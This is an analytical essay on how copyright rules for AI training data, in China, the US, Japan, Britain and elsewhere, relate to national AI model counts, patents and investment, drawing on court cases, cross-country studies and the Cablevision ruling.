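The national committee for cybersecurity standards gave more detailed instructions in a technical document of February 2024. It told providers not to collect web pages whose owners have refused collection, for example through robots.txt. This resembles the EU's opt-out but is not part of copyright law. The committee also told providers to check their data for infringement risks before training and to leave out any material they find infringing. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force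 since January 2026, commits the state to building up training data resources but does not create a copyright exception.

### Chinese courts and enforcement

Courts have applied these rules in two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator produced pictures of Ultraman on request. The court ordered the site's operator to block such pictures and pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The rights holder also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data, but the court refused because the operator had bought access to another company's model and had not trained it.

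In the Hangzhou case, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained small add-ons that made an existing image model draw him, and shared the add-ons. The court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it should have noticed what its users were doing with such a famous character. The court awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,100), and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024.

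The court's reasoning in the Hangzhou case was better for developers than the result. The court suggested that copying works to train a generative model can be reasonable use unless someone shows that the purpose is to use the works' original expression, or that the training interferes with their normal use or unreasonably harms their owners. This is close to the Japanese exception. However, the case was about a platform's responsibility for its users, and Chinese courts don't have to follow each other's decisions the way American lower courts must follow those of their appeals courts. Sag and Yu nevertheless count China among the countries moving towards allowing training in some circumstances, and cite competition in AI as one reason.

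In a more direct test, four illustrators sued the social media company Xiaohongshu in the Beijing Internet Court for training an image generator on their pictures. The court heard the case in June 2024.

Chinese regulators can also act before a service launches. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. The process clearly does not stop companies from launching models, but officials may still check training data for copyright problems. The regulator's published list names the services and their providers but does not describe their datasets, so outsiders cannot tell from it how closely anyone checked the data. A provider that breaks Article 7 faces penalties under other laws or, if those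 laws do not cover the violation, a warning, an order to correct the problem and possibly a suspension. The Measures set no fine of their own, although an earlier draft did.

### Classifying two unsettled systems

Researchers who compare countries will find it hard to decide whether the United States and China are permissive, as the example of the start-up that copied a million openly accessible news articles, a third of them with opt-outs, shows. In the United States, it could use all the articles under Alsup's reasoning, but under Chhabria's it might lose a lawsuit to publishers who could prove that its model reduced their sales. In China, it would need permission for all of them under the text of Article 24, but perhaps for none under the Hangzhou reasoning. If it offered its model to the Chinese public, it would be expected to leave out the third with opt-outs under the 2024 technical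 document.

Whether a country counts as permissive also depends on the year. The two rulings that make the United States look permissive came in 2025, so developers in 2022 could not have relied on them. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic trained their models without knowing whether they would win in court, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek trained theirs under a statute that appeared to forbid much of the copying. If developers in these two countries did better than British ones, this could show that an uncertain rule restricts less than a clear prohibition, but it would not show what happens when there is no rule.

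Costs can also appear long after the copying. Anthropic downloaded its pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and got approval for the settlement in 2026. Annual statistics would therefore show several years of growth with no apparent legal cost, and then a very large bill. Ross, by contrast, closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, as Brinsa recounts, five years before the appeals court ruled. So legal risk can end a small company's product while the law is still unsettled, even in a country that looks permissive. A count of released models would miss any later products that Ross might have built.

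## Do countries with looser rules develop more AI models?

Model counts show no simple link between a country's copyright rules and the number of AI models it develops. In 2025 the United States, where developers rely on fair use, produced 50 notable models. China, whose copyright statute appears to forbid much of the copying, produced 30. Japan and Singapore have some of the world's loosest rules, but neither was credited with a notable model that year. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. They are hard to interpret because most countries produce very few notable models and differ in much more than their copyright law.

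### How a model gets counted

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results, historical significance or a high training cost. A training cost is high if it is at least $1 million and at least 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model to date. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

This threshold works against smaller countries. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's tabulation of Epoch's data, gives a maximum training cost of about $388 million, which puts the threshold at about $3.9 million. A Japanese company that spends $2 million on every model would once have qualified but no longer would, even if its models had improved. The list's coverage also varies by country. Epoch AI says Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically", and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence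 Index Report 2025* (2025) warns that the list may miss releases from countries that get less attention.

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a joint model can count for several countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a similar rule. Joint work is common, and Malik's table of all the models Epoch tracks, notable or not, lists 43 from France alone and 35 from the United States and France together.

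Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. Stanford HAI's ranking of organisations counts its work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, while Britain had one. If half of Google's models counted as British, Britain would have six or seven and overtake South Korea. Epoch AI labels organisations tied to several countries "Multinational", which may explain why at least six of the year's 95 notable models belong to none of the countries on Stanford HAI's chart.

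None of these methods records where a model was trained, although which country's copyright law applies depends on that location. The counts therefore show how many models a country's institutions produce, not how much training happens there.

| | Rule for commercial training | People (millions) | Models in 2023 | Models in 2024 | Models in 2025 | Data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
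| United States | Fair use, case by case | 340 | 61 | 40 | 50 | 5,427 |
| China | Unsettled | 1,410 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 449 |
| Japan | Permissive | 124 | 4 or fewer | None listed | None listed | 222 |
| Singapore | Permissive | 6 | 4 or fewer | None listed | None listed | Not in top 15 |
| EU | Opt-out | 450 | At least 8 | 3 | 1 | At least 1,461 |
| France | Opt-out | 69 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 322 |
| United Kingdom | Restrictive | 69 | 4 or fewer | None listed | 1 | 523 |
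| South Korea | No dedicated exception | 52 | 4 or fewer | 1 | 5 | Not in top 15 |

The 2023 counts come from the 2024 edition of the Index, as reposted in Mindstream's *AI Index State of AI in 13 Charts*, and the 2024 and 2025 counts come from the editions that followed. Readers can compare countries within a year but not across years, because Epoch keeps adding and reclassifying models. For example, the world total for 2024 was 61 in one edition and 98 in the next.

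The Next Web (2026) overlooks this revision when it reports that China's count doubled from 15 to 30. According to the 2026 edition, releases fell in every major area in 2025, so China's revised count for 2024 must be above 30. The 2025 figures may also rise, since they come from a snapshot taken on 12 February 2026 and Epoch AI was still updating its files in November.

### Ranking the laws and the models

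A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A defensible order from most to least permissive is Japan, Singapore, the United States, South Korea, France, China and the United Kingdom. South Korea comes fourth because it has a fair use clause similar to the American one but no exception for data mining.

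The correlation between this order and the number of notable models in 2025 is about −0.4, so the more permissive countries tended to have fewer models. It becomes −0.3 if we count models per head, or if we move China up to fourth place because of the Hangzhou court's reasoning. But with only seven countries, a correlation weaker than about 0.79 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. Leaving out Japan and Singapore changes the correlation to +0.6, so this comparison can't support either side.

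*Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, by Douzenis of the consultancy Oxford Economics, reaches a more favourable conclusion about permissive rules. It compares copyright law with AI performance (research, digital infrastructure, readiness and adoption) in Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, especially in research. Singapore, with the most flexible rules of the seven, did well in all four areas, while Australia, with the least flexible, performed modestly in frontier research.

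However, India, Malaysia and Thailand also have weaker infrastructure, less talent or less investment, as Douzenis acknowledges, so their copyright law may have little to do with their results. Citing Japan, Douzenis also concludes that legal flexibility "on its own is not enough". The article discusses each of the seven economies individually except South Korea, which had more notable models in 2025 than any of the others.

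### The countries that do not fit

Japan is the strongest counterexample to the idea that permissive rules produce models. According to The Japan Times (2025), Japan produced no foundation models from 2019 to 2023, while the United States produced 182 and China 30. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications acknowledges in *AIの進展に伴う新たな課題*, a white paper section on new challenges from AI, that the country trails the leaders in technology, industry and use. Japanese developers do train large models, and Japan appears in Our World in Data's series of systems that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. But these models have rarely been expensive or influential enough for Epoch's list.

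Singapore provides much weaker evidence because it is so small. If it produced notable models at the American rate per head, it would average about 0.9 a year and, by chance, produce none in four years out of ten. At the same rate, Japan would produce 18 a year.

China fits the claim that legal limits slow AI development better if we classify it by what developers can do in practice rather than by the wording of its laws. Its companies trained on whatever data they could get, and no court stopped them. Classified this way, China is fairly permissive and has many models, which is consistent with the claim. But this also means that the wording of a law is a poor measure of how much it restricts developers, and most comparisons between countries are based on wording.

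France also offers some support for the claim. It has about as many people as Britain and a looser rule, and it produced four notable models in 2024 and 2025 to Britain's one. It had fewer data centres and, according to Stanford HAI, only $320 million in public AI contracts in 2013–24, against Britain's $1.6 billion. But one company, Mistral, made all three of France's 2024 models, so the comparison might look very different if its founders had set up in London. Still, Mistral shows that a company can build notable models in a country with an opt-out rule.

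South Korea and Japan are neighbours with advanced electronics industries, but South Korea developed more models despite its stricter rules. It has no dedicated data mining exception, yet it produced five notable models in 2025, four of them from the electronics group LG. Its government supports several companies, including LG, through a national programme to build large models. This support may have outweighed any legal disadvantage, or Korean developers may have considered their fair use clause good enough.

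### Japan before and after 2019

Comparing whole countries mixes the law with everything else about them. A difference-in-differences calculation removes whatever stays constant, such as language or geography, by comparing changes:

effect = (Japan after − Japan before) − (similar countries after − similar countries before)

The second bracket stands in for the counterfactual, as Sorland did for Norland. This works only if Japan would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the other countries did.

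France, South Korea and the UK are reasonable comparisons, as wealthy countries with established AI research. Large general-purpose models barely existed before 2019, so we can set the "before" figure at zero everywhere. If we treat all the notable models of 2025 as models of this kind, and Japan's count as zero, the calculation is:

- Japan's change: 0 − 0 = 0
- Average change in the other three: (1 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 − 0 = 2.3
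- Estimated effect: 0 − 2.3 = −2.3 models a year

Taken literally, the estimate means that the looser law reduced Japan's output by two models a year. That is hard to believe, since permission to copy doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Other differences between Japan and these countries must have mattered more. The estimate is also based on just seven models, four of them LG's. Without LG, the average for the other countries falls to one and the estimate shrinks to −1. France is also an imperfect comparison because EU countries had to introduce their own mining exception by 2021.

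The calculation can't rule out a modest benefit from the law. Suppose Japan would have averaged 0.4 notable models a year without the law, and the law raised this by a quarter, to 0.5. If models arrive at random, the chance of a year with none is 67% without the law and 61% with it, so an empty year is weak evidence either way. Even if we knew the 0.4 exactly, we would need more than 300 years of counts to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Japan's record does make a very large benefit implausible, unless other factors would have left the country even further behind without the law.

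Patents are more numerous than models, so chance affects patent counts less. The 2025 Stanford HAI report gives the number of AI patents granted per 100,000 people in 2023 and the growth since 2013, so we can calculate the 2013 rate.

| | 2013 | 2023 | Multiple | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.98 | 4.58 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| South Korea | 1.51 | 17.27 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| United Kingdom | 0.06 | 0.52 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
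| France | 0.08 | 0.43 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Patenting grew by a smaller percentage in Japan than in any of the other three countries. In absolute terms, Japan's increase of 3.6 was 1.9 below the average of the others, but 3.2 above their average if South Korea is excluded. Whether Japan did better or worse than the others therefore depends on whether South Korea is included, and on whether we expect countries to grow by the same percentage or by the same amount. We can't safely assume either, because the countries started at such different levels.

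Six of the ten years also came before the law took effect, and many AI patents are unrelated to training on protected works. Japan had allowed some data mining since 2009, so the 2019 reform loosened rules that were already fairly permissive. A country that moved from a ban to full permission might see a larger effect.

### Britain's falling share

The UK government puts Britain's share of notable models in 2025 at 0%, based on a count of British companies' models. Stanford HAI credits British institutions with one of the 95 notable models worldwide, or about 1%.

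The earlier fall in Britain's share, from about 11% in 2010–14 to about 3% in 2020–24, probably happened because other countries' output grew several times over while Britain's stayed roughly level. By Malik's count, Epoch's full database has 106 models from 2010–14, so 11% of the notable ones can't be much more than 12. Stanford HAI's totals for 2020–24 add up to 436, and 3% of that is about 13. Britain would have needed about 48 models to keep its 11% share.

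Britain long did well under its current rule for commercial training. HolonIQ's *Total number of machine learning systems by country, 2022* (2023), also based on Epoch's data, still ranks Britain second, slightly ahead of China, with about a fifth of the American total of 255 systems.

The same rule may restrict developers more now than it once did. DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, became famous for programs that learned to play games such as Go, largely by practising. Such programs need few or no protected works, whereas leading language models now learn from tens of trillions of tokens, mostly copied from the web and from books. A ban on unlicensed copying would have barely affected a games laboratory in 2015 but could stop a language model developer today. If this explains Britain's decline, the country should have declined most in language and image models and little in games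 or robotics, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

Part of the decline may come from labelling. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, and Malik's table lists 43 models under DeepMind and 93 under Google DeepMind. If Epoch treats DeepMind as British and Google DeepMind as multinational, the merger would have lowered the count of British models even if no one moved abroad.

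The rest of Europe has also done badly under a looser rule. All of Europe had two notable models in 2025, one British and one French. Germany had none despite its opt-out rule and 529 data centres, so copyright can't be the main reason it had none.

British start-ups that want to leave mostly give reasons other than copyright. The UK government cites a survey in which about a third were considering relocation. More than 25% named better funding and a larger market as reasons, while just over 10% named regulation, which covers much more than copyright. Britain's AI sector grew by 79% a year between 2022 and 2024 under the same copyright law. Most of that sector doesn't train frontier models, so its growth does not show that the law is harmless to companies that want to train them.

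### Computing power, money and researchers

Access to computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for these differences. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. A country that only doubled its capacity each year would have 22% of its original share of world capacity after three years. This alone could reduce its share of expensive models as sharply as Britain's fell.

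The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, but Stanford HAI warns that these counts don't reflect each site's size or computing capacity. American models have generally taken more computation to train than Chinese ones, though American developers have not reported figures for recent models. China still produced 30 notable models in 2025, so a country can make many models without using as much computation on each. These counts don't show whether it can also make the best ones.

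Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web. The gap in the number of notable models is far smaller, perhaps because the investment figures exclude much of what the Chinese state and companies like Alibaba spend from their own budgets. Alibaba made 11 of China's 30 notable models.

The number of notable AI models a country produces is much more closely related to how many leading AI researchers work there than to how permissive its law is. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reprints a ranking by *The Economist* of the countries where first authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work. In 2025 China came first, followed by the United States, South Korea and Britain. Singapore was sixth and France ninth, while Japan had dropped out of the top ten since 2016. Across the seven countries,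 the rank correlation with notable models is about 0.87 for NeurIPS authors and −0.4 for permissive law.

Researchers may also move to countries because companies there are building models, so we can't read the 0.87 as the effect of talent. Strict copyright rules might also drive a laboratory and its researchers abroad, in which case a comparison that held talent constant would understate the damage from those rules. In Japan, though, the number of leading researchers fell relative to other countries while the law became more permissive.

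## What do statistical comparisons across countries find?

Researchers who compare many countries have found that those with looser copyright rules tend to produce more data-mining research, AI patents and AI start-ups. Estimates of the difference range from about 5% more to three times as much. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to copyright, because countries with looser rules often have other advantages, and researchers disagree about which countries have loose rules.

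Most of these studies use regression, a method for estimating how an outcome differs between countries with different laws when other measured characteristics are the same. A simple version looks like this:

outcome = a + b × permissive law + c × income + d × population + error

"Permissive law" is 1 for countries with a loose rule and 0 for others, so b is the gap between the two groups after adjusting for income and population. If the researcher leaves out a confounder, such as computing power, b will include part of its effect.

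### Papers, patents and research budgets

Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021), in *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where academics needed the rights holder's consent to mine works they could lawfully access. They counted 18,441 articles on data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014, and divided each country's count by its total research output to adjust for country size. They sorted the laws into four categories according to whether such consent was required, and controlled for income per head, population and broadband access.

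Their preliminary 2015 version, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, contains averages for each category. A country-year is one country in one year.

| Could academics mine without consent? | Mining articles per 1,000 | Country-years | Gap from first row after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.54 | 528 | – |
| Probably not | 0.67 | 162 | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Probably | 1.64 | 71 | +1.47 |
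| Yes | 0.60 | 6 | +0.36 (not significant) |

The threefold gap is between countries classed as "probably" and those classed as "no". The countries with the clearest permission, Japan from 2010 and Britain from 2014, did hardly better than the strictest group. Handke and colleagues consider these six observations too few to analyse and suspect that a new exception takes years to have its full effect. Both points are fair, but they mean that the result depends on countries such as the United States, where permission was only probable.

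A threefold gap also seems too large for copyright alone to explain, because the articles include conceptual and methodological work that may not require copying anyone's publications. Mining research also grew rapidly over the period, and South Korea, Canada and China joined the "probably" group only around 2012. The 2015 regressions don't control for the year, so part of the gap may arise because the permissive observations tend to come from later years. The controls for income and total research output, which also grew, partly correct for this.

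In *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, compared countries' AI publications, participation in open-source AI projects, patent filings and new AI companies. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute, Peukert groups countries by their copyright rules. Green countries, such as the United States, Japan and the UK, have broad copyright exceptions. Yellow countries, including most of the EU, allow data mining with restrictions, and red countries, including most of South America, allow only excerpts. After controls for income, population and research spending, green countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than red ones.

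*R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector* (Palmedo, 2017) found that companies making computers, phones, semiconductors and similar equipment spent 5.25% more on research and development where fair use applied, or 6.16% more in a sample without American firms. Fair use countries also received more patents, but that result was statistically weaker. The study used company-level data, with at least 960 observations for each year from 2000 to 2014. Seven countries had fair use during some or all of that time: the United States, the Philippines, Singapore, Israel, Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea. Palmedo controlled for each firm's workforce and sales, national income, the year and any permanent differences between countries.

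Palmedo's explanation is that fair use lets consumers record, copy and share more material, so they buy more devices and manufacturers have more reason to develop them. This has little to do with training data. Even if the 5.25% figure is right, we can't use it to estimate how much an AI developer would gain from permission to copy books.

### How 38% relates to half a per cent

In a later study for the European Parliament, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), Peukert gives a figure that looks much smaller. Research output, patents and start-ups grow about 0.5% faster in countries with a copyright exception for data mining, or a similar exception, than in countries without one.

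The two results can both be true, because the 38% is a difference in how many patents countries produce and the 0.5% is a difference in how fast their output grows. Peukert does not specify the period for the 0.5%. If two countries started level and one grew 0.5% faster, it would be 38% ahead after about 65 months if the rate is monthly, or 65 years if it is yearly. A monthly rate fits the 38% better, since even the American fair use statute, which dates from 1976, is less than 65 years old. A yearly rate is also possible if the permissive countries were already ahead at the start. The period matters because the gap after ten years would be 82% at the monthly rate but only 5% at the yearly rate.

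The comparisons also involve different groups. The 38% gap is between green and red countries, while the 0.5% gap is between countries with and without an exception, and those with an exception presumably include yellow countries too.

If the law caused the entire 38% gap, a red country would be losing 28% of the patents it would otherwise have had (1 − 1/1.38). That is a delay of nearly a year if output grows by 40% a year, and more than three years if it grows by 10%. But this is the loss from having a law like those of most South American countries. It doesn't show how much the EU, which is mostly yellow, would gain from turning green, and it is even less informative about Britain, because Peukert already counts Britain as green.

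### Is copyright the cause?

Peukert calls the relationship a correlation and acknowledges that cross-country studies can control for only a few factors, such as the rule of law, population, prosperity and research intensity. Peukert does not list computing power, venture capital or the number of leading AI researchers. In the seven countries compared earlier, the number of leading researchers was much more closely related to model counts than copyright law was.

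AI development may also influence the law. A country with a large technology industry has more companies asking for an exception, and a government that wants to compete in AI has a reason to grant one. Sag and Yu name competition in AI as one reason China is moving towards permission. In such cases, a regression would still attribute AI development to the looser law that it helped to produce.

All four of Peukert's outcomes point the same way, which makes the result less likely to be a fluke or a quirk of how companies file patents. This agreement does little to rule out confounders, though, because a country with many good computer scientists will have more publications, open-source work, patents and start-ups, whatever its copyright law. The four outcomes are also measured in the same countries, with the same classification of laws, so they provide much less evidence than four independent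 tests would.

Handke and colleagues have a better argument that strict laws reduce data mining research. They used an index of the rule of law, which measures how far people trust and follow a society's rules. A strict law should hold researchers back more where people obey it, but obedience should make no difference where the law allows mining. If strict countries did little mining because their universities were old-fashioned, there would be no obvious reason for obedience to matter. Wealth also can't easily explain why strict countries with a stronger rule of law do less mining research, because countries with a stronger rule of law are usually richer and so should do more.

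The study found that, among countries requiring consent, those with a stronger rule of law had a smaller share of data-mining research. In the 2015 version, each additional point on the rule-of-law index was associated with 0.64 fewer data-mining articles per thousand. We would expect this pattern if copyright were the cause.

But the argument holds only if the relationship is also weaker in permissive countries, and the 2015 figures do not show this. The regression includes an interaction term, which measures how much the relationship differs between the two groups. The term is +0.04, so the relationship is −0.64 in strict countries and −0.60 in countries that probably allowed mining. The term is not statistically significant, which means the regression did not detect a difference between the groups. Handke and colleagues interpreted it as meaning that the rule of law has no effect in less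 restrictive countries. Something other than copyright could therefore be lowering the share of mining research in countries with strong institutions. For example, researchers there might prefer other names for the same methods, which the search would have missed because it looked for the exact phrase "data mining".

The 2021 article uses a more comprehensive analysis and again finds less data mining research in countries where the law requires consent and people tend to obey the law. This is evidence that the consent requirement reduces research only to the extent that countries where researchers don't need consent don't also have less of this research when people tend to obey the law.

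Palmedo accounts for permanent differences between countries more thoroughly by comparing each country with itself over time. The United States had fair use throughout, so the estimate depends instead on the few countries that adopted it during the period. Researchers tend to underestimate the uncertainty when so few countries change their law. Other things may also have changed at the same time. Handke and colleagues report that South Korea and Israel introduced fair use after trade agreements with the United States. A trade agreement could itself lead electronics companies to spend more on research.

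The economist George Ford criticised a related study by Sean Flynn and Palmedo in his review *The Vanishing Benefits of Fair Use*. PASA and DALRO, two South African organisations that represent publishers and license their works, attached his review to their *Supplementary Submission on 'Fair Use'* (2021).

### Which countries are permissive?

All these results depend on how the researchers classified the laws, and they did not agree.

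| | Handke and colleagues, 2015 | Peukert | Palmedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably allowed | Green | Fair use |
| Japan | Allowed from 2010 | Green | No fair use |
| United Kingdom | Allowed from 2014 | Green | No fair use |
| Most EU countries | Not allowed | Yellow | No fair use |

Of these countries, only the United States is classified as permissive in all three studies. Some of the differences in classification are justified because the researchers asked different questions. Handke and colleagues studied academics, who can mine data freely in Britain if their research is non-commercial. Palmedo studied one kind of copyright exception, which Japan does not have.

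Peukert's classification of Britain as green is harder to defend. Green countries are supposed to let developers reproduce and share data for AI training, yet commercial developers have fewer rights in Britain than in the EU, which is yellow. British law is not about to change either, since the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in March that the government had no current proposal for an AI training exception.

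A country's score for how freely its law allows training on data should depend on the outcome being studied. Britain could reasonably be labelled green (permissive) in a study of academic papers, but not in a study of start-ups. If a study uses one score for every outcome, a green label may reflect freedom in academic research, or simply a country's wealth and strong universities. Controlling for income helps only if there are enough rich countries with strict laws and poorer countries with loose ones to compare.

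Sources also disagree about when countries adopted fair use and which countries have it. Handke and colleagues date Taiwan's fair use provision to 2003 and Israel's to 2008, but testimony to American trade officials published by Infojustice (2017), a website on intellectual property policy, dates both to 2006 or 2007. Handke and colleagues list Malaysia among the countries with narrower "fair dealing" rules, while Palmedo counts it as a fair use country. These details matter most in studies like Palmedo's, which compare the years before and after a legal change.

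An invented example shows how much the labels given to a few countries can matter. Six countries have the same population and income. Country C has many AI start-ups and a copyright exception that, like Britain's, covers only non-commercial research. Country F has few start-ups and lets companies mine works unless the owner opts out. One researcher counts C as permissive and F as restrictive. A second counts both as restrictive, and a third counts C as restrictive and F as permissive.

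| Country | AI start-ups a month | First researcher | Second researcher | Third researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | Permissive | Permissive | Permissive |
| B | 8 | Permissive | Permissive | Permissive |
| C | 18 | Permissive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| D | 12 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| E | 10 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| F | 8 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Permissive |
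| Permissive average | | 14 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Restrictive average | | 10 | 12 | 13.3 |
| Permissive countries have | | 40% more | The same | 20% fewer |

The first researcher would conclude that permissive laws help, the second that they make no difference and the third that they hurt, all from the same data. How a researcher classifies each country matters less in a larger sample, but even a study of many countries may have only a few in its permissive group.

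Random classification errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so poor coding could also hide some of the harm that strict rules do. But putting Britain in the green group is not a random error, and it probably makes green countries look better than they should, because Britain attracts more AI investment than all but two other countries.

### What the outcomes leave out

None of these studies counts AI models. Patents, papers and start-ups are more numerous and so easier to analyse, but countries can rank very differently on them. In 2023 Japan was granted almost nine times as many AI patents per person as Britain, yet in 2025 Britain had one notable model and Japan had none. Many AI start-ups build products on existing models and never assemble a large training dataset, so a ban on unlicensed copying would hardly affect them. If such companies account for most of Peukert's 32% gap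 in new ventures, copyright is unlikely to explain it.

Handke and colleagues studied academic articles from a time when most European academics needed consent to mine data. The EU and Britain now have exceptions for such research, so today's dispute is about commercial developers, whom the study did not cover.

Some of the gains from looser copyright law can go abroad. *2018 Special 301 Comment* (Palmedo, 2018) reports that foreign affiliates of American companies have higher profits and income in countries with open copyright exceptions. These affiliates employ people and pay taxes in those countries, but some of the profit goes to owners in the United States.

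More recent work by consultancies uses broader measures. Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026), the study behind Douzenis's article, covers seven Asia-Pacific economies and uses four measures of performance. Two of these, infrastructure and adoption, depend less directly on training data than research does, because a country can build data centres and use foreign models under almost any copyright rule.

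Douzenis supports the comparison with figures of 38% more patents and 32% more ventures. These match Peukert's results, so they are not independent confirmation. Peukert's restrictive group also includes most of South America, which Douzenis does not mention, so the figures are a poor guide to what Australia, for example, might gain from changing its law.

Oxford Economics names no funder on the report's web page. It describes the work of the team responsible as analysis "to influence policy, demonstrate value and strengthen their reputation". Google and CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, commissioned Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, which estimates the value of the EU's commercial mining exception. Google has a direct interest in that exception, which its opponents in *Like Company v Google* want the EU's highest court to read narrowly.

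## What happened to investment when earlier copyright and privacy rules changed?

A sudden legal change in one country is better evidence than a comparison of many countries at one point in time, because a country's wealth and universities hardly change in the months around a court ruling. If investment jumps there but not in similar countries, few things other than the ruling can explain it. Ideally, the change is unexpected and nothing else changes at the same time. Investors who expect a change will act early, and governments often pass legislation together with other reforms.

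Economists have studied several changes to copyright and privacy rules, including court rulings about recording television. Investment shifted after some of them, but the published estimates of how much it shifted are much less certain than they look.

### The Cablevision ruling

In 2006 Cablevision, an American cable company, announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of at home. Television companies sued and won in March 2007, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision in August 2008. It held that a 1.2-second buffer did not count as a copy. The ruling mattered to cloud computing because any company that stored its customers' films and music could have faced the same lawsuit.

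Investors had reason to worry about such lawsuits. Record companies had sued the backers of Napster, a music-sharing service, and the backers settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of at least $100 million. In *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015), venture capitalists said that start-ups could not simply buy licences because the rights were too complicated and the owners too suspicious.

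The ruling seems to have surprised investors. Over two days, the shares of 25 listed cloud companies rose 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points more than expected from the overall market's movement. The 2007 decision, which fitted earlier case law, had barely affected their prices.

Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment in American and European cloud companies, using data on 243 firms. Cloud companies' share of American venture investment in information technology rose from 3.2% in the ten quarters before the ruling to 6.3% in the ten quarters from July 2008. The European share rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. The American increase was about 2.5 percentage points larger, equivalent to about $730 million. When they used dollar amounts instead of shares, the estimate rose to as much as $1.3 billion.

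Even the lower figure, $728 million, is larger than the whole increase in investment. American cloud companies received $1.31 billion before the ruling and $1.85 billion after it, a rise of $537 million. The ruling could have added $728 million only if investment would otherwise have fallen. It might have, because the financial crisis began weeks after the ruling and American venture investment in IT fell by roughly 30%. But European cloud investment grew by 27% during the same crisis. If American cloud investment would also have grown by 27% without the ruling, the ruling would account for only $185 million.

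| Assumption about American cloud investment without the ruling | Investment without the ruling | Extra investment due to the ruling | Share of the actual $1,847 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows by the same percentage as in the EU | $1,662 million | $185 million | 10% |
| Its share of IT venture investment changes as in the EU (lowest published estimate) | $1,119 million | $728 million | 39% |
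| It follows the EU in dollars, after adjusting for other venture investment (highest published estimate) | $579 million | $1,268 million | 69% |

The European figures are also a weak basis for comparison. EU cloud companies received $70 million in the ten quarters before the ruling and $89 million after it, $34 million of which came in a single quarter. With so little data, the margin of error around the $728 million estimate runs from about $200 million to $1.3 billion.

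Lerner and Rafert's most convincing check compares American states. The ruling was binding only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Afterwards, the odds that a venture deal in those states involved a cloud company roughly doubled compared with the rest of the country. The financial crisis can't easily explain this, although New York's start-ups may have been catching up for other reasons.

Another check compares companies that rent out storage, which should benefit more from the ruling, with companies that sell ready-made software. It doesn't show that the two groups responded differently. Only the storage companies showed a statistically significant increase, but the software estimate was about three-quarters as large (0.89 percentage points, compared with 1.17 for storage) and less precise.

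How the researchers identified cloud companies may also have affected the result. They started with firms whose database description included the word "cloud", then added others from industry lists. If American start-ups adopted the fashionable label sooner than European ones, the data would show a surge in American cloud investment even if investors were funding the same kinds of business as before.

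It is also unclear how much of the money was new. Relative to Europe, the share of American IT venture investment going to cloud companies rose while the share going to internet companies in general fell, so investors may have moved money from one kind of start-up to another. Some activity may also have moved within the country. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, chose New York to take advantage of the ruling. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided that Aereo infringed copyright, which made investors' position uncertain again. The investment data end in 2010, so they can't show whether the increase lasted.

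The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, helped fund the research, along with Harvard Business School and an academic network in Toulouse. The CCIA later commissioned Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which rescales the Cablevision estimate to present-day Britain.

### Rulings against similar services in France and Germany

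European courts were less friendly to online recorders. The French company Wizzgo launched one in May 2008. By November, a Paris court had banned the company from recording the main channels and ordered it to pay damages. Wizzgo and its French competitors shut down. In Germany, district courts ruled against Shift.tv in 2006 and Save.tv in 2007. On appeal, a Dresden court ruled against Shift.tv but in favour of Save.tv. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice sent both cases back, so German companies faced years of uncertainty rather than a clear ban.

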